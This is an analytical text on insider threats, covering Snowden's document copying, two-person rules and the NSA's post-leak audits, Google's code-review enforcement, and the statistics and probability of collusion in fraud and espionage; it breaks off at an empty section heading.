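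James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2014 that the NSA would probably have detected Snowden much sooner had he been at its Maryland headquarters. This is plausible but untestable. The Reuters report concerns a building that opened in January 2012, but Snowden spent his year with Dell at an older underground site nearby. The report does not establish what monitoring the older site had. Software designed to spot unauthorised downloads might also have treated his transfers as authorised, as the existing alerts did.

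### The dispute over his motives

The House Intelligence Committee called Snowden "a disgruntled employee" in its published highlights. Its main evidence from his time in Hawaii is an argument in June 2012. He had installed a software update that crashed several servers, and a manager sent administrators a sarcastic email about it. Snowden accused the manager of finger-pointing and copied in an executive several levels higher. He received a reprimand on June 22 and three days later made an apology, which the manager accepted. He began the mass downloads 20 days after the reprimand.

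Snowden has said his "breaking point" was Clapper's testimony to Congress about surveillance in March 2013. By the committee's dates, he was already copying documents in bulk eight months earlier, so the testimony cannot explain why he started. But the sequence does not prove that the argument was the cause either. The committee's review mentions a colleague from an earlier posting who remembered Snowden saying that the government had overreached on surveillance. Another colleague, in Hawaii, recalled that Snowden had no qualms about the legality of the NSA's work.

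Snowden told the European Parliament that he had raised concerns with more than ten officials before he leaked the documents. The committee found no evidence of this, though its staff had not interviewed his supervisors directly.

When the committee's summary came out in September 2016, Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received documents from Snowden, attacked it in an article for The Century Foundation. The summary said that Snowden had never earned a high school equivalency qualification, but Gellman had seen official records showing that he passed the test in 2004 with 3,550 points, when he needed 2,250. The summary also said that shin splints, not broken legs, had ended Snowden's army training. Gellman reported that Snowden's army papers recorded stress fractures in both shins.

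The full review, released that December, mentions the diploma records in a footnote and acknowledges that shin splints can develop into stress fractures. The summary also accused Snowden of having "doctored" his CIA performance evaluations. The full review describes him manipulating the font in the performance-review software, which is closer to Gellman's account that he changed only how the page looked. Gellman conceded that Snowden had lied about his medical leave.

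The Intercept reported that Snowden called the full review "rifled with obvious falsehoods", although he conceded that he might have been a pain to work with. The committee's errors on these personal details are a reason to be cautious about its judgement of his character. They matter less for its account of the copying, which relies mostly on NSA technical records and partly matches what Anderson had said in 2013.

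The missing controls would have obstructed a whistleblower as much as a spy, so their absence is not evidence for or against Snowden's decision to disclose the documents. Whether he was right depends on what the surveillance programmes did, what the public gained from learning about them and what harm the disclosures caused.

### What the 1.5 million figure counts

The House Intelligence Committee's review states that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents from two classified networks, one belonging to the NSA and one shared across the intelligence agencies, though the committee called this number an estimate in the statement it released with the declassified review. The estimate excludes 374,000 blank documents that he downloaded from an army message system.

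Keith Alexander, the NSA's director until 2014, said of Snowden that the agency could accurately count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded", which was more than a million documents (interview quoted by The Intercept, 2014). He did not claim to know how many Snowden had taken. The journalist Charlie Savage wrote that the 1.5 million were essentially the files indexed by a search program Snowden had run (quoted in emptywheel's *One-Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank*, 2017). Clapper later said that Snowden had taken less than officials first thought, according to Newsweek.

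Snowden says he took far fewer documents than the official total. In an account reproduced in Truthdig's *Surveillance, Spying Practices Have Brought U.S. to ‘Brink of the Abyss’*, he also says he tried to leave clues to show investigators which files he had copied and which he had only touched, but that they missed the clues. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 documents, less than 0.1% of the official total, but that does not show how many he had.

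The figure of 1.5 million is best read as an official estimate of how many documents Snowden could have taken, and it is probably higher than the number he did take. Defense Department reviewers had to examine all 1.5 million because they could not rule any out. A reliable record of what he removed would have saved them much of that work, even if nobody had read it until he was gone.

### Limiting, dividing and recording an administrator's powers

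An alert based only on volume works badly for administrators. If the threshold is low, ordinary maintenance sets it off, and if it is high, an administrator can copy a great deal without reaching it. A better check compares what the administrator did with what somebody asked for:

Unexplained copies = copies made − copies the approved task required

Suppose a manager asks an administrator to move 40,000 files to a new server, and the log shows 80,000 copies, half on the new server and half on his personal drive. A volume alert set at 100,000 would not go off, but comparing the log with the request would reveal 40,000 copies nobody requested. For this check to work, someone other than the administrator must write the request, and the log must be protected and read, unlike the FBI's log of Hanssen's searches. The check would still miss an administrator who misused only the copies the task required.

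Dividing an administrator's powers makes an organisation less dependent on the log. Few administrators need both to move files within a network and to take them out of it. The House committee concluded that three fairly simple measures would have dramatically reduced what Snowden could remove, or stopped him altogether: automatically detecting malicious use of bulk download tools, disabling removable media for staff who do not need it for their work, and requiring two people for every transfer to such media. An organisation can also encrypt its files and give the keys to another team, so that the person who maintains the storage cannot read the files.

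Limiting the number of administrators would have helped less in this case, because most of the documents were open to anyone with the right clearance. The NSA also had to restrict who could read each document. Such restrictions make it harder to share information, and intelligence agencies, like the FBI, had widened access after September 11, 2001, to share more. Joel Brenner, a former NSA inspector general, told NPR that the agency had to share information quickly with people who needed it while keeping it from those who could do harm.

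## Two-person rules for privileged access

On June 23, 2013, two weeks after Edward Snowden identified himself, the NSA's director promised a two-person rule for the agency's system administrators. The idea came from nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the US military began requiring at least two authorised people to be present wherever anyone could tamper with or launch a weapon. In the underground control centres for Minuteman missiles, the launch switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both, so the rule does not depend on either officer choosing to follow it.

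A computer network needs some substitute for that distance. The second person's job is also harder on a network, because an administrator's colleague may have to judge a dozen unfamiliar requests in a day, while a launch officer knows exactly what a valid order looks like.

### The four parts of the rule

Suppose a hospital administrator wants to copy the patient database to a portable drive for a software supplier. He files a request that names the database, the drive and the reason. A second administrator, who does not report to him and whom he did not choose, calls the supplier to confirm that it needs the data. The system keeps the drive disabled until both have approved, then allows that one copy. A log that neither can edit records the request, the approval and what the first administrator copied.

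The rule is much weaker if any of these parts is missing. If the only reason given is "maintenance", the colleague has nothing to check. A colleague who works for the requester may be afraid to refuse. If the system does not enforce the rule, an administrator who means harm can skip it. Without a record, nobody can later compare the copy with the request, or notice that one approver has never turned anything down.

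The rule stops a bad request only if several things go right:

Chance of stopping it = chance the rule covers the action × chance the approver examines it × chance the approver recognises the problem × chance the approver refuses

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps went right. With invented figures of 90%, 70%, 50% and 80%, the overall chance is about 25%. If the approver understood the work well enough to recognise 90% of bad requests instead of 50%, the overall chance would rise to about 45%. The calculation leaves out insiders who never try because they would have to get past a colleague.

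### What the second person can see

If the rule requires two people to be present, the second person can watch the screen, ask questions and stop the job halfway. But a single command can copy thousands of files before the observer has finished reading it. Watching is also dull, and the observer may stop paying attention after a few uneventful hours. A junior observer may not like to ask a senior colleague what a command does.

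Prior approval gives the second person time to think, and the two people need not be in the same building. However, the approver sees only the requester's description of the work. An administrator could ask to move 200 files and then move 20,000. The system can prevent this by running only the approved command, or by opening only the approved files for a limited time. Rushed approvals are harder to prevent, because an approver who receives 80 requests a day and has an hour for them can spend only 45 seconds on each.

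Split credentials divide a secret, such as a password, between two people. The crude method gives each person half of it. If the secret is the four-digit number 4821, the person who holds "48" needs at most 100 guesses to find the rest. A better method gives one person a random four-digit number, say 7350, and the other person 7471, chosen so that the last four digits of the sum, 14,821, are the secret. Neither number on its own narrows down the 10,000 possibilities.

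With split credentials, the second person may see only that a colleague wants access. Once access is granted, an administrator left alone can do anything the account allows. The protection also disappears if people share their credentials, as Snowden's colleague did. Senior staff do this too. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) describes a senior executive who gave an assistant the passwords to a profile on a classified system. The assistant used it only for harmless administrative work on the executive's behalf, but under a two-person rule the assistant would have counted as the executive.

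Compulsory code review lets the second person read the exact change before it takes effect. Google describes it as a form of multi-party authorization, in which an action needs more than one person's approval. The reviewer sees more of what will happen than under other two-person rules, but has to understand the code. A change of 2,000 lines can take days to follow, and a deliberate flaw may look just like an honest mistake. Reviewers who don't understand a change may approve it because its author is the expert.

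### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has published an unusually detailed account of how it enforces code review. Binary Authorization for Borg checks programs before they start on Borg, the system that runs Google's software across its data centres. When Google (2019) first released a paper on these checks, it defined insider risk to include malicious employees and outsiders who have taken over an employee's credentials.

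Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the process:

1. An engineer writes a change, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it. The owners of the affected system must approve changes to it.
2. An isolated build system turns the source code into a program. It also signs a certificate that identifies the source code and contains a digital fingerprint of the program, so any later alteration invalidates the signature.
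3. When somebody asks Borg to run the program, Borg checks that it meets the policy for that service. If it does not, Borg refuses, even if the person asking has the authority to deploy software.
4. At least once a day, an automatic check looks for running programs that no longer comply and alerts the service's owners.

The policies are code, so changing one also requires a review. This partly solves the problem Saltzer and Schroeder raised of who can change the list of permissions. Settings are reviewed too, so an engineer can't get harmless code approved and then use a different setting to change what it does. Investigators could also read the source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months even if its author never submitted it to the main repository.

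The automatic check establishes where the code came from, but it cannot show that the reviewer understood it. It doesn't quite guarantee that a review took place either, since Google writes that submitting code to the repository "generally implies" that somebody has reviewed it.

In an emergency, an engineer can override the block by giving a reason. The system then saves a snapshot of the code and notifies Google's central security team and the service's owners. Google can no longer prevent misuse in that case, but it can still detect it and identify who was responsible. This is reasonable for a faulty program that engineers can quickly replace, but a malicious program might copy users' data before anybody reads the alert.

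Google often does not review outside developers' code as closely as its own, and services without sensitive data can have looser policies or turn the check off. Google also makes exceptions for high-frequency data analysis and for machine-learning code that engineers change repeatedly during experiments, because human review before each run is a poor fit for this work. It uses other controls in these cases but does not describe them.

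### What the NSA announced and what auditors examined

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told a House committee in June 2013 that the agency had at least 1,000 system administrators. Five days later he announced the two-person rule on ABC News, along with plans to track what administrators did and took, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* Fox News reports that Ashton Carter, the deputy defense secretary, said in July that administrators now had to work with a colleague when accessing sensitive compartmented intelligence, the kind of material Snowden had leaked.

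The NSA also drew up 40 "Secure the Net" initiatives, and in June 2015 it told Congress it had completed 34. Congress asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to check. Between January and July 2016, auditors examined seven initiatives they considered especially important for controlling privileged access. They visited NSA headquarters and sites in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, but not Hawaii, where Snowden had worked.

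| Initiative | Verdict | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new model for system administration | Effective | The model had tiers of access based on people's tasks. |
| Count the administrators | Effective | The NSA sorted them into tiers and withdrew privileges from users who did not need them. |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Three of the four sites had unlocked server racks, and the NSA had no guidance on managing keys. |
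| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partial | The requirement did not extend to all high-risk users. |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective | The NSA could not document a reduction, and the number later rose. |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents, who may copy data using removable media | Not effective | The NSA could not document a reduction, and the number rose over the next 12 months. |
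| Monitor privileged users' activity | Not effective | The monitoring technology did not cover all of their activity. |

The two-person initiative in the audit covered rooms full of equipment, so it does not show whether the NSA ever enforced the rule that Alexander and Carter had described for data. That rule may be among the other 33 initiatives, but the government blacked out most of their names before releasing the audit.

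The two rules would stop different acts. A second person in a machine room can stop somebody from removing a drive from a server, but an administrator can copy files over the network without entering the room. The auditors found that sites followed consistent procedures for authorising entry. Inside, however, an unlocked rack could expose equipment that a visitor had no reason to touch.

The auditors repeatedly asked how many privileged users the NSA had before and after its cuts, but the agency could not document either number. Officials said they had kept the original count in a spreadsheet they no longer had. Between July and September 2013, the agency withdrew privileged access from some users and made them reapply by email. The auditors accepted that this produced a baseline, but the NSA had reported it as a reduction. The number of privileged users then rose.

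Something similar happened with data transfer agents. The NSA's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so in January 2014 it required everyone who wanted the role to apply. Fewer people applied than the agency had estimated, and it counted the difference as a reduction in the number of agents, although it had no evidence to support the estimate.

The journalist Marcy Wheeler, quoted by Schneier in *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* (2017), suggested that somebody at the NSA had made the two lists unavailable or that an adversary had made them unusable. The audit contains no evidence of either, and careless record-keeping would explain the loss just as well. An agency that does not know who its privileged users are cannot be sure that a two-person rule covers them all.

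### The NSA's reply and later inspections

The NSA agreed with all the auditors' recommendations, although the Department of Defense Inspector General found some of its responses incomplete. The agency called its progress "a good news story", given the size of its network and missions that changed daily. It also argued that no single measure could eliminate insider risk and that its layers of protection had reduced it significantly.

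The NSA and the auditors disagreed most sharply over a sentence in the audit reporting that, according to one of the agency's senior technology officials, the NSA was more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks and planning how to reduce them. The NSA wanted the sentence to reflect its sense of urgency. The auditors accepted that the agency was reacting to an emergency and that some risk would always remain, but they left the sentence in. The NSA did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, almost three years after the leak.

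When the audit became public in 2017, the agency told FCW, in *Watchdog*, that it had one of the world's most complicated computing environments and had never stopped strengthening its controls. That complexity reasonably explains slow progress on monitoring thousands of systems, but it hardly explains why server racks were left unlocked.

The machine-room problem lasted for years. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), covering the six months to March, lists two-person access among its significant outstanding findings, stating that the controls "are not properly implemented for data centers and equipment rooms". The office repeated the finding in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) for the next six months, which also describes unsecured equipment racks at an NSA office serving two military commands. But the same report rates the agency's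 overall management of identities and access at level 3 out of 5, meaning that the NSA had consistently implemented its policies.

It is unclear whether the NSA has since fixed the problem. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's report for the six months to March 2023 lists older open recommendations only by date and number. One comes from an audit dated June 19, 2015, the same date as an internal NSA audit of server security that the Defense Department's auditors had cited. At least one recommendation from that audit therefore seems to have remained open for almost eight years.

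### When colleagues protect each other

Launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana work underground in pairs, and each has a duty to stop the other from breaking the rules. In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that officers there had cheated on monthly tests on launch procedures. By the end of the month it had suspended 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch force. Some had shared or received answers, while others had known about the cheating and not reported it. Investigators discovered the cheating when they found test answers on an officer's phone during an unrelated drug investigation.

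The cheating shows that dozens of people whom the Air Force had screened for reliability would cover for one another. Many believed that anything short of a perfect score would damage their careers, so reporting a colleague could seem crueller than helping one cheat. The cheating did not break the two-person rule for launching missiles, and nearly all the launch officers passed when the Air Force retested them.

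An officer who ignores cheating on a test might still refuse to join an unauthorised launch, because the stakes are much higher. Deciding on an administrator's request is usually more like deciding whether to report cheating. The request is routine and comes from someone the approver will have to keep working with. Refusing it causes immediate embarrassment, while approving it will probably do no harm.

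Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, warned managers in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) not to assume that staff follow security rules. Deadlines, the hope of promotion, and ties to friends or family can lead employees to bend them. The guide also warns against assuming that insiders never conspire. Its cases include the 1984 assassination of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her bodyguards.

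Sagan argued in a 2004 article that adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure. Each guard may leave the hard work to the others, and each is another potential insider. A two-person rule can have the same effect if the approver assumes that the requester has checked everything and the requester relies on the approver to catch mistakes. Bunn and Sagan relied heavily on cases where security failed, so their work shows how such rules can break down but not how often they do.

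An organisation can make it easier for approvers to refuse requests by choosing them from another team, so that their careers do not depend on the requester. It can also let them ask for more information, or pass a request to a third person, without accusing anyone. But approvers must understand the work, and in a small specialist team the only people who do may be the requester's close colleagues.

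### Cost and delay

Dave Frymier, then the chief information security officer at the technology company Unisys, told Route Fifty that the two-person rule was expensive but one of the better solutions available. The cost depends heavily on whether the second person must be present for the work or only approve it beforehand. If each of the NSA's 1,000 administrators spent two hours a day on work that required a colleague to be present, the colleagues would spend 2,000 hours a day watching, the equivalent of 250 full-time jobs. If each administrator instead made four requests a day for prior approval, and a request took five minutes to examine, the approvers would need about 333 hours a day, or about 42 full-time jobs.

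Reducing the number of administrators lowers the cost and leaves fewer people to watch. Unisys found it had more than 100 administrators for its Microsoft systems and cut the number to fewer than 15. Organizations can also save money by applying the rule only to actions that could do serious or irreversible harm, such as copying sensitive data off the network, deleting backups or changing the audit logs, and not to routine tasks such as restarting a print server.

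The harm from delay is harder to estimate. If a server fails at 3 a.m. and the only approver is asleep, the organisation must wait, pay for somebody to be on call or allow an exception. Exceptions are tempting because the damage from an outage is obvious, while the benefit of the rule is usually invisible. Managers should therefore count exceptions and review each one afterwards. If engineers use them for a tenth of their changes, exceptions have become routine.

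### Has the rule stopped an insider?

No public case appears to show a compulsory two-person rule stopping a malicious insider. Google has not published how many malicious changes its reviewers or software blocked. The Defense Department's auditors examined whether the NSA had put its controls in place, not whether they had prevented anything.

The indirect evidence for two-person rules is better. Many of the insiders in earlier sections did their damage alone, through actions that a second person could have questioned, and the House Intelligence Committee thought a two-person rule would have hindered Snowden. The chance discoveries at Medco and Fannie Mae also show that a competent second reader can recognise sabotage.

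The lack of a documented success is weak evidence against the two-person rule. An insider whose request is questioned can call it a mistake and withdraw it, and nobody will record an attempted crime. If the rule deters an insider from making the request, that leaves no trace. Intelligence agencies would also have good reason to keep a success secret.

An organisation could learn more by testing its own approvers. With senior managers' permission, a security team could mix 100 harmless requests that approvers ought to refuse into ordinary work over several months, and count the refusals. This would give a rough estimate of how often approvers notice a problem with a request and refuse it. It would not count sensitive actions that bypass the rule altogether. To find those, the organisation would have to compare its approvals with a complete log of what its administrators did.

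## Fraud and collusion among insiders

Testing approvers with harmless requests shows how often they notice a problem, but not whether one would help a colleague steal. A two-person rule gives no protection when both people collude. The best evidence on how often insiders work together comes from fraud cases, because investigators have recorded thousands of them and usually know who took part.

### Ordinary commands and trusted staff

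In their 2004 banking study, the U.S. Secret Service and CERT/SEI found that 15 of the 23 incidents were fraud. Insiders used simple, legitimate commands in 87% of the 23 incidents and had active accounts in 78%. Only 23% of the insiders held technical jobs, and most of the rest worked in customer service, clerical or professional posts.

Starting in the autumn of 1996, two coworkers at a credit union took money to improve people's credit reports by removing unfavorable entries and adding made-up favorable ones. Their jobs included updating these reports, so they already had the permission they needed. The losses exceeded $215,000. Requiring a second employee to approve each change would have helped only if the approver had been someone other than the other conspirator.

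The costliest insider in the study, a currency trader, hid losses of more than $600 million between 1997 and early 2002. He had written much of the software his bank used to record and audit trades. He needed no accomplice to get past the auditors, because they reported to his supervisor. When they raised concerns about him, the supervisor told them to stop in case he became frustrated and quit.

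In 2012 the U.S. Secret Service and CERT/SEI published a study of 67 more recent insider cases, nearly all frauds and mostly in the financial sector. Of the 61 insiders whose role was clear, 31 were managers. The median loss was about $200,000 for managers and $112,000 for other staff. Managers' frauds lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 for other staff, and accountants' frauds lasted 41. One accountant was solely responsible for the accounts of two client companies. She added a fake employee to one company's payroll and collected the wages for six years, until the owner noticed money was missing while preparing to buy a house.

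On average, the insiders had worked for the victim for more than five years before they began the fraud, so checks at hiring could not have found it. The victims then took an average of almost 32 months to detect the fraud in the 47 cases with full dates, although other breakdowns in the same study imply an average nearer 25 months.

Managers sometimes got subordinates to help with a fraud without telling them about it. This defeats separation of duties without collusion, because the second person performs their step honestly. In more than one case, a manager insisted on delivering customers' account statements by hand, supposedly as good service, because he had altered them. The researchers recommended that employers stop allowing regular exceptions of this kind, however senior the person asking.

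### How many of the bank insiders had partners

The researchers concluded that only 16% of the frauds in the 2012 study involved collusion. Their chart of the 67 insider cases shows 13 with collusion, 40 without and 14 unknown. Thirteen is 16% of 80, the total when the 13 frauds by outsiders that the researchers added for comparison are included. The 13 collusion cases are 19% of the insider cases, and 25% of the 53 in which the researchers knew whether there was collusion. If all 14 unknown cases involved collusion, the figure would be 40% of the insider cases.

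Nine of the 13 insiders with partners worked only with outsiders, one worked only with other insiders, and three worked with both. Many of the outsiders had the job of turning stolen customer data into money, for example by posing as the account holder. The four cases involving another insider, 8% of those where it is known whether the insider had partners, matter most for a two-person rule because an outsider cannot approve an insider's request.

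The 2004 figures are similar. There were 26 insiders in 23 incidents, so at most three incidents, or 13%, could have involved more than one insider. But in 74% of the incidents, someone else who took part or stood to gain knew about the scheme, and in 22% co-workers knew. Insiders rarely seem to have worked with a colleague, but they had often told someone about the scheme.

### The largest survey of fraud at work

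A far larger set of cases comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest in a series of surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Between July and September 2025, the ACFE asked its certified examiners to describe the largest insider fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of the 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable, and these came from 143 countries and territories.

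| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get past controls that would stop one person. That is plausible, but a large fraud may also need more people to carry it out. The median loss for a pair is $125,000, or $62,500 each, which is barely more than the $55,000 for someone acting alone. For three people, the median loss is $324,000, or $108,000 each, so the larger groups do seem to have taken money that a lone fraudster could not easily reach.

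The share of frauds involving groups, 49%, is probably too high for fraud in general, because each examiner reported only their largest case and group frauds tend to be larger. If only 13% of frauds involved a group, and these were always larger than the others, an examiner choosing from five cases would report a group fraud about 50% of the time (1 − 0.87⁵). Group frauds are not always larger, so the actual distortion for an examiner with five cases is smaller. However, 29% of the examiners had investigated more than 20 cases in two years, which gave them more to choose from.

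Some of the partners were outsiders. When examiners identified the partners, 48% of the answers were other employees, 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. If these are shares of the cases with partners, about 24% of all the frauds involved a second employee. The median loss was higher when the partner was a customer ($372,000) or a vendor ($240,000) than when it was another employee ($200,000).

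The survey and the 2012 study differ less than their headline figures of 49% and 16% suggest. ACFE found collusion in 33% of cases in the United States and Canada, fairly close to the corrected 25% for the American cases in the 2012 study. The two also cover different kinds of fraud. The 2012 study included only insiders who had used information technology, while 45% of the cases in the survey involved corruption, such as bribes and kickbacks, which usually takes at least two people.

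### Who reports fraud

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the survey, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method of detection. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 24% of all the frauds.

Audits did better in the 2012 study, detecting 41% of the frauds for which the U.S. Secret Service and CERT/SEI knew the victim's method of detection. Customer complaints, co-workers' suspicions and other non-technical methods detected 39%, and fraud-monitoring software detected only 6%. The researchers noted that software may have stopped other frauds before they did enough damage to reach the Secret Service.

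ACFE claims that employees whose organisations offered fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. It bases this on the fact that 71% of employee whistleblowers had received such training and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees, so most whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference. A fairer comparison divides each share by the share of organisations in the same position:

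(71 ÷ 67) ÷ (29 ÷ 33) ≈ 1.2

On these figures, trained employees were about 20% more likely to submit a successful tip, not over 100% more likely. The 20% estimate is rough because it assumes all organisations are the same size.

The survey's evidence for hotlines has a similar weakness. The median loss was $100,000 at organisations with a hotline and $150,000 at those without. But 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones. The smaller organisations were also less likely to have each of the other controls in the survey. A hotline may well help, but the survey data cannot separate its effect from that of the other controls.

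Whistleblowers who do not use a formal channel most often go first to their direct supervisor, as they did in 32% of such cases. The supervisor may be part of the scheme, so staff need at least one other person to tell.

### Sabotage, theft and espionage

No survey of comparable size covers the other kinds of insider act, so any comparison has to rest on smaller collections and individual cases.

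Sabotage seems the least likely insider crime to involve accomplices. The 2005 study covered 49 incidents and 49 saboteurs, which suggests one insider per incident, unless the researchers profiled only the main offender in each. A former administrator seeking revenge may already have all the access he needs. A partner could expose him, and there is usually no money to share. The grievance is also often personal, so colleagues who got the bonus or kept their jobs have less reason to join in.

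Insiders who share a grievance may act together. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Cappelli and colleagues, 2013) describes three insiders who ran the computer systems of a company that supplied insurance data. For more than eight months they deleted critical information, locked people out of machines and programmed the computers to erase the evidence. The company discovered the sabotage when each of them demanded more than $150,000 to settle a discrimination claim. Requiring one of the three to approve another's work would not have stopped them, because all three were involved.

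An insider can copy information alone, but may need help to get all of it or to use it. In the only case in the 2012 study that involved insiders and nobody else, two employees combined their separate access to intellectual property. Collins and colleagues describe another case, in which a day trader and the head of his trading department wrote a program to collect confidential press releases from a news distribution service that was their employer's business partner. They used more than 350 of the releases to make over $7 million on the stock market. *A Risk Mitigation Model* (Cappelli, Moore and Shaw, 2006) found that almost half of those who stole confidential information had already accepted another job. Their most likely partner was probably the new employer or a co-founder, not a colleague who was staying behind.

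Espionage nearly always involves an outsider to receive the secrets, but some spies also have help from a second insider. The best-known American example is the ring run by the navy radioman John Walker, who began selling naval codes to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. In the mid-1970s, shortly before he retired, he recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, also a navy radioman. He later recruited his brother Arthur, who worked for a defence contractor, and his son Michael, a sailor. Walker lost his own access when he retired, but he continued spying by using the access of the people he recruited.

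Walker also tried to recruit his daughter Laura, who was in the army. She refused, but the ring carried on for several more years. In 1984 Whitworth wrote anonymously to the FBI, offering to expose a spy ring, but he stopped writing before the FBI identified him. Walker's former wife, Barbara, who had known about his spying for years, reported him that November, and the FBI arrested him the following May. The ring gave Walker new sources of secrets after he left the navy, but each person he recruited could also expose him.

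### Why the rates are hard to compare

Case counts also depend on whether the researcher counts people or schemes. PERSEREC's total of 209 is a count of people. Suppose a database contains four spies who worked alone and one ring of four. Half of the eight spies colluded, but only one of the five schemes involved collusion. The same cases therefore produce a higher collusion rate when the researcher counts people.

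Some accomplices never appear in the records. CERT's collection relies on court findings, so it may omit an accomplice who makes a deal, resigns quietly or leaves too little evidence, and the main offender will then appear to have acted alone. In the case of the three saboteurs, courts convicted only two. An investigator who has a confession and a recovered laptop may see little reason to look for anyone else. In 14 cases in the 2012 study, it was unknown whether the insider had an accomplice.

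The records might also overrepresent groups, because a scheme with four members has four people who can confess, quarrel or boast, and so may be easier to discover than a lone fraud. But a group that includes the person responsible for checking the accounts may go undetected longer than a lone fraudster. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The records probably undercount partners in known cases, but this does not show that groups are more common among insiders who were never caught.

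### If two people must both be corrupt

A second person would add a lot of protection if employees were corrupt independently of one another. If each employee were corrupt with probability *p*, both members of a pair would be corrupt with probability *p*². With *p* = 0.001, that is one pair in a million, compared with one employee in 1,000, so the second person would make the organisation 1,000 times safer.

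But corruption in one person may well be connected with corruption in another. Two colleagues may resent the same manager, know the same outsider or have talked each other into it. The correlation, *r*, measures this connection on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means that either both people are corrupt or neither is. For two people with the same *p*, it is defined as:

*r* = (chance both are corrupt − *p*²) ÷ *p*(1 − *p*)

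Rearranging gives:

Chance both are corrupt = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.05, the first term is 0.000001 and the second is about 0.00005. The total is about 0.000051, or one pair in 19,600. A second person makes the organisation about 20 times safer, rather than 1,000 times, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the correlation.

| Correlation | Chance that both are corrupt | Gain over one person |
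|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 0.05 | about 1 in 19,600 | 20 times |
| 0.2 | about 1 in 5,000 | 5 times |

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *r* for real colleagues. But the pattern holds whenever *r* is much larger than *p*, because the gain is then roughly 1 ÷ *r*. Better vetting that cut *p* to one in 10,000 would lower the risk from every employee, but adding a second person would still reduce it only about 20-fold. An organisation has to lower the correlation to increase that factor, which is another reason to choose approvers from a different team.

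The calculation also assumes that an honest approver always stops a bad request. In practice, a careless approver may be a much bigger problem than a corrupt one. With *r* = 0.05, the partner of a corrupt employee has about a 5% chance of being corrupt too. If honest approvers miss half of all bad requests, the chance that a bad request gets through is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.53

The second person then only about halves the organisation's risk. Removing the correlation entirely would barely change this, but halving the share of bad requests that honest approvers miss would cut the figure to about 29%. An organisation whose approvers approve nearly everything should fix that before it addresses friendships between them.

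### If the insider can ask around

The first calculation takes a pair as given. An insider who can choose the approver may instead approach one colleague after another until somebody agrees. Each approach can end in one of three ways: the colleague agrees, reports it, or refuses and says nothing. Only after a silent refusal can the insider try again. If *a* is the chance that a colleague agrees and *b* is the chance that a colleague reports the approach, then with a large pool of colleagues:

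Chance of finding a partner before a report = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Colleagues who refuse but don't report the approach are left out of the formula because they only delay the result. If 1% of colleagues would agree and 50% would report the approach, the insider's chance of success is 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or about 2%. If only 5% would report it, the chance rises to 0.01 ÷ 0.06, or about 17%. The same share of colleagues is corrupt in both cases, but the insider is more than eight times as likely to succeed in the second because fewer colleagues report the approach.

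This assumes that the insider asks colleagues at random, that each decides independently, and that a single report ends the attempt. Walker instead approached relatives and a close friend, who were presumably more likely than strangers to agree and less likely to report him. If an insider can find a group of colleagues of whom 5% would agree and 5% would report the attempt, the chance of success is 50%. People who refuse may also change their minds. In the 2012 study, a branch manager refused to sell customers' account details to a friend of his father's until his father persuaded him.

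The easiest defence is to stop the insider from choosing the approver. If the system assigns one approver at random and does not let the requester ask for another, the chance of getting someone willing is 1%, even if nobody reports anything. If the requester can try ten colleagues in turn, the chance is about 8%, even with a 5% reporting rate. The system should therefore treat a refusal as a decision and record it where the next approver can see it, so that the requester cannot resubmit the request to someone else. Random assignment works less well in a small team, where the requester may know all the possible approvers and can approach them beforehand.

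Raising the reporting rate helps most when the rate is low. Raising it from 5% to 10% cuts the insider's chance of success from 17% to 9%, while raising it from 50% to 55% hardly changes that chance. A colleague can help without proof of a crime by reporting that somebody asked for an approval that made no sense.

The organisation also has to act on the report. If half of all colleagues report an approach but the organisation acts on only one report in ten, the effective rate is 5%, and the insider's chance is back to 17%. In one case in the 2012 study, a temporary bank employee stole more than $92,000 in cash deposits from 12 customers over three months. All 12 complained that their money had not reached their accounts, but the bank did not investigate until the twelfth complaint.

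## Bribery and foreign recruitment of technology staff

The branch manager who sold customers' account details did so for a friend of his father's. Criminal groups, brokers and foreign governments similarly recruit technology staff to get customer records, designs or a way into a network, because paying somebody who already has access can be easier than breaking in.

Outsiders recruit some insiders by approaching them, while other insiders volunteer by contacting a buyer. An outsider can also place someone in a job under a false identity. Employers can ask staff to report approaches, but this will not expose volunteers, who are never approached, or planted workers, who will not report the outsider.

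### How an approach develops

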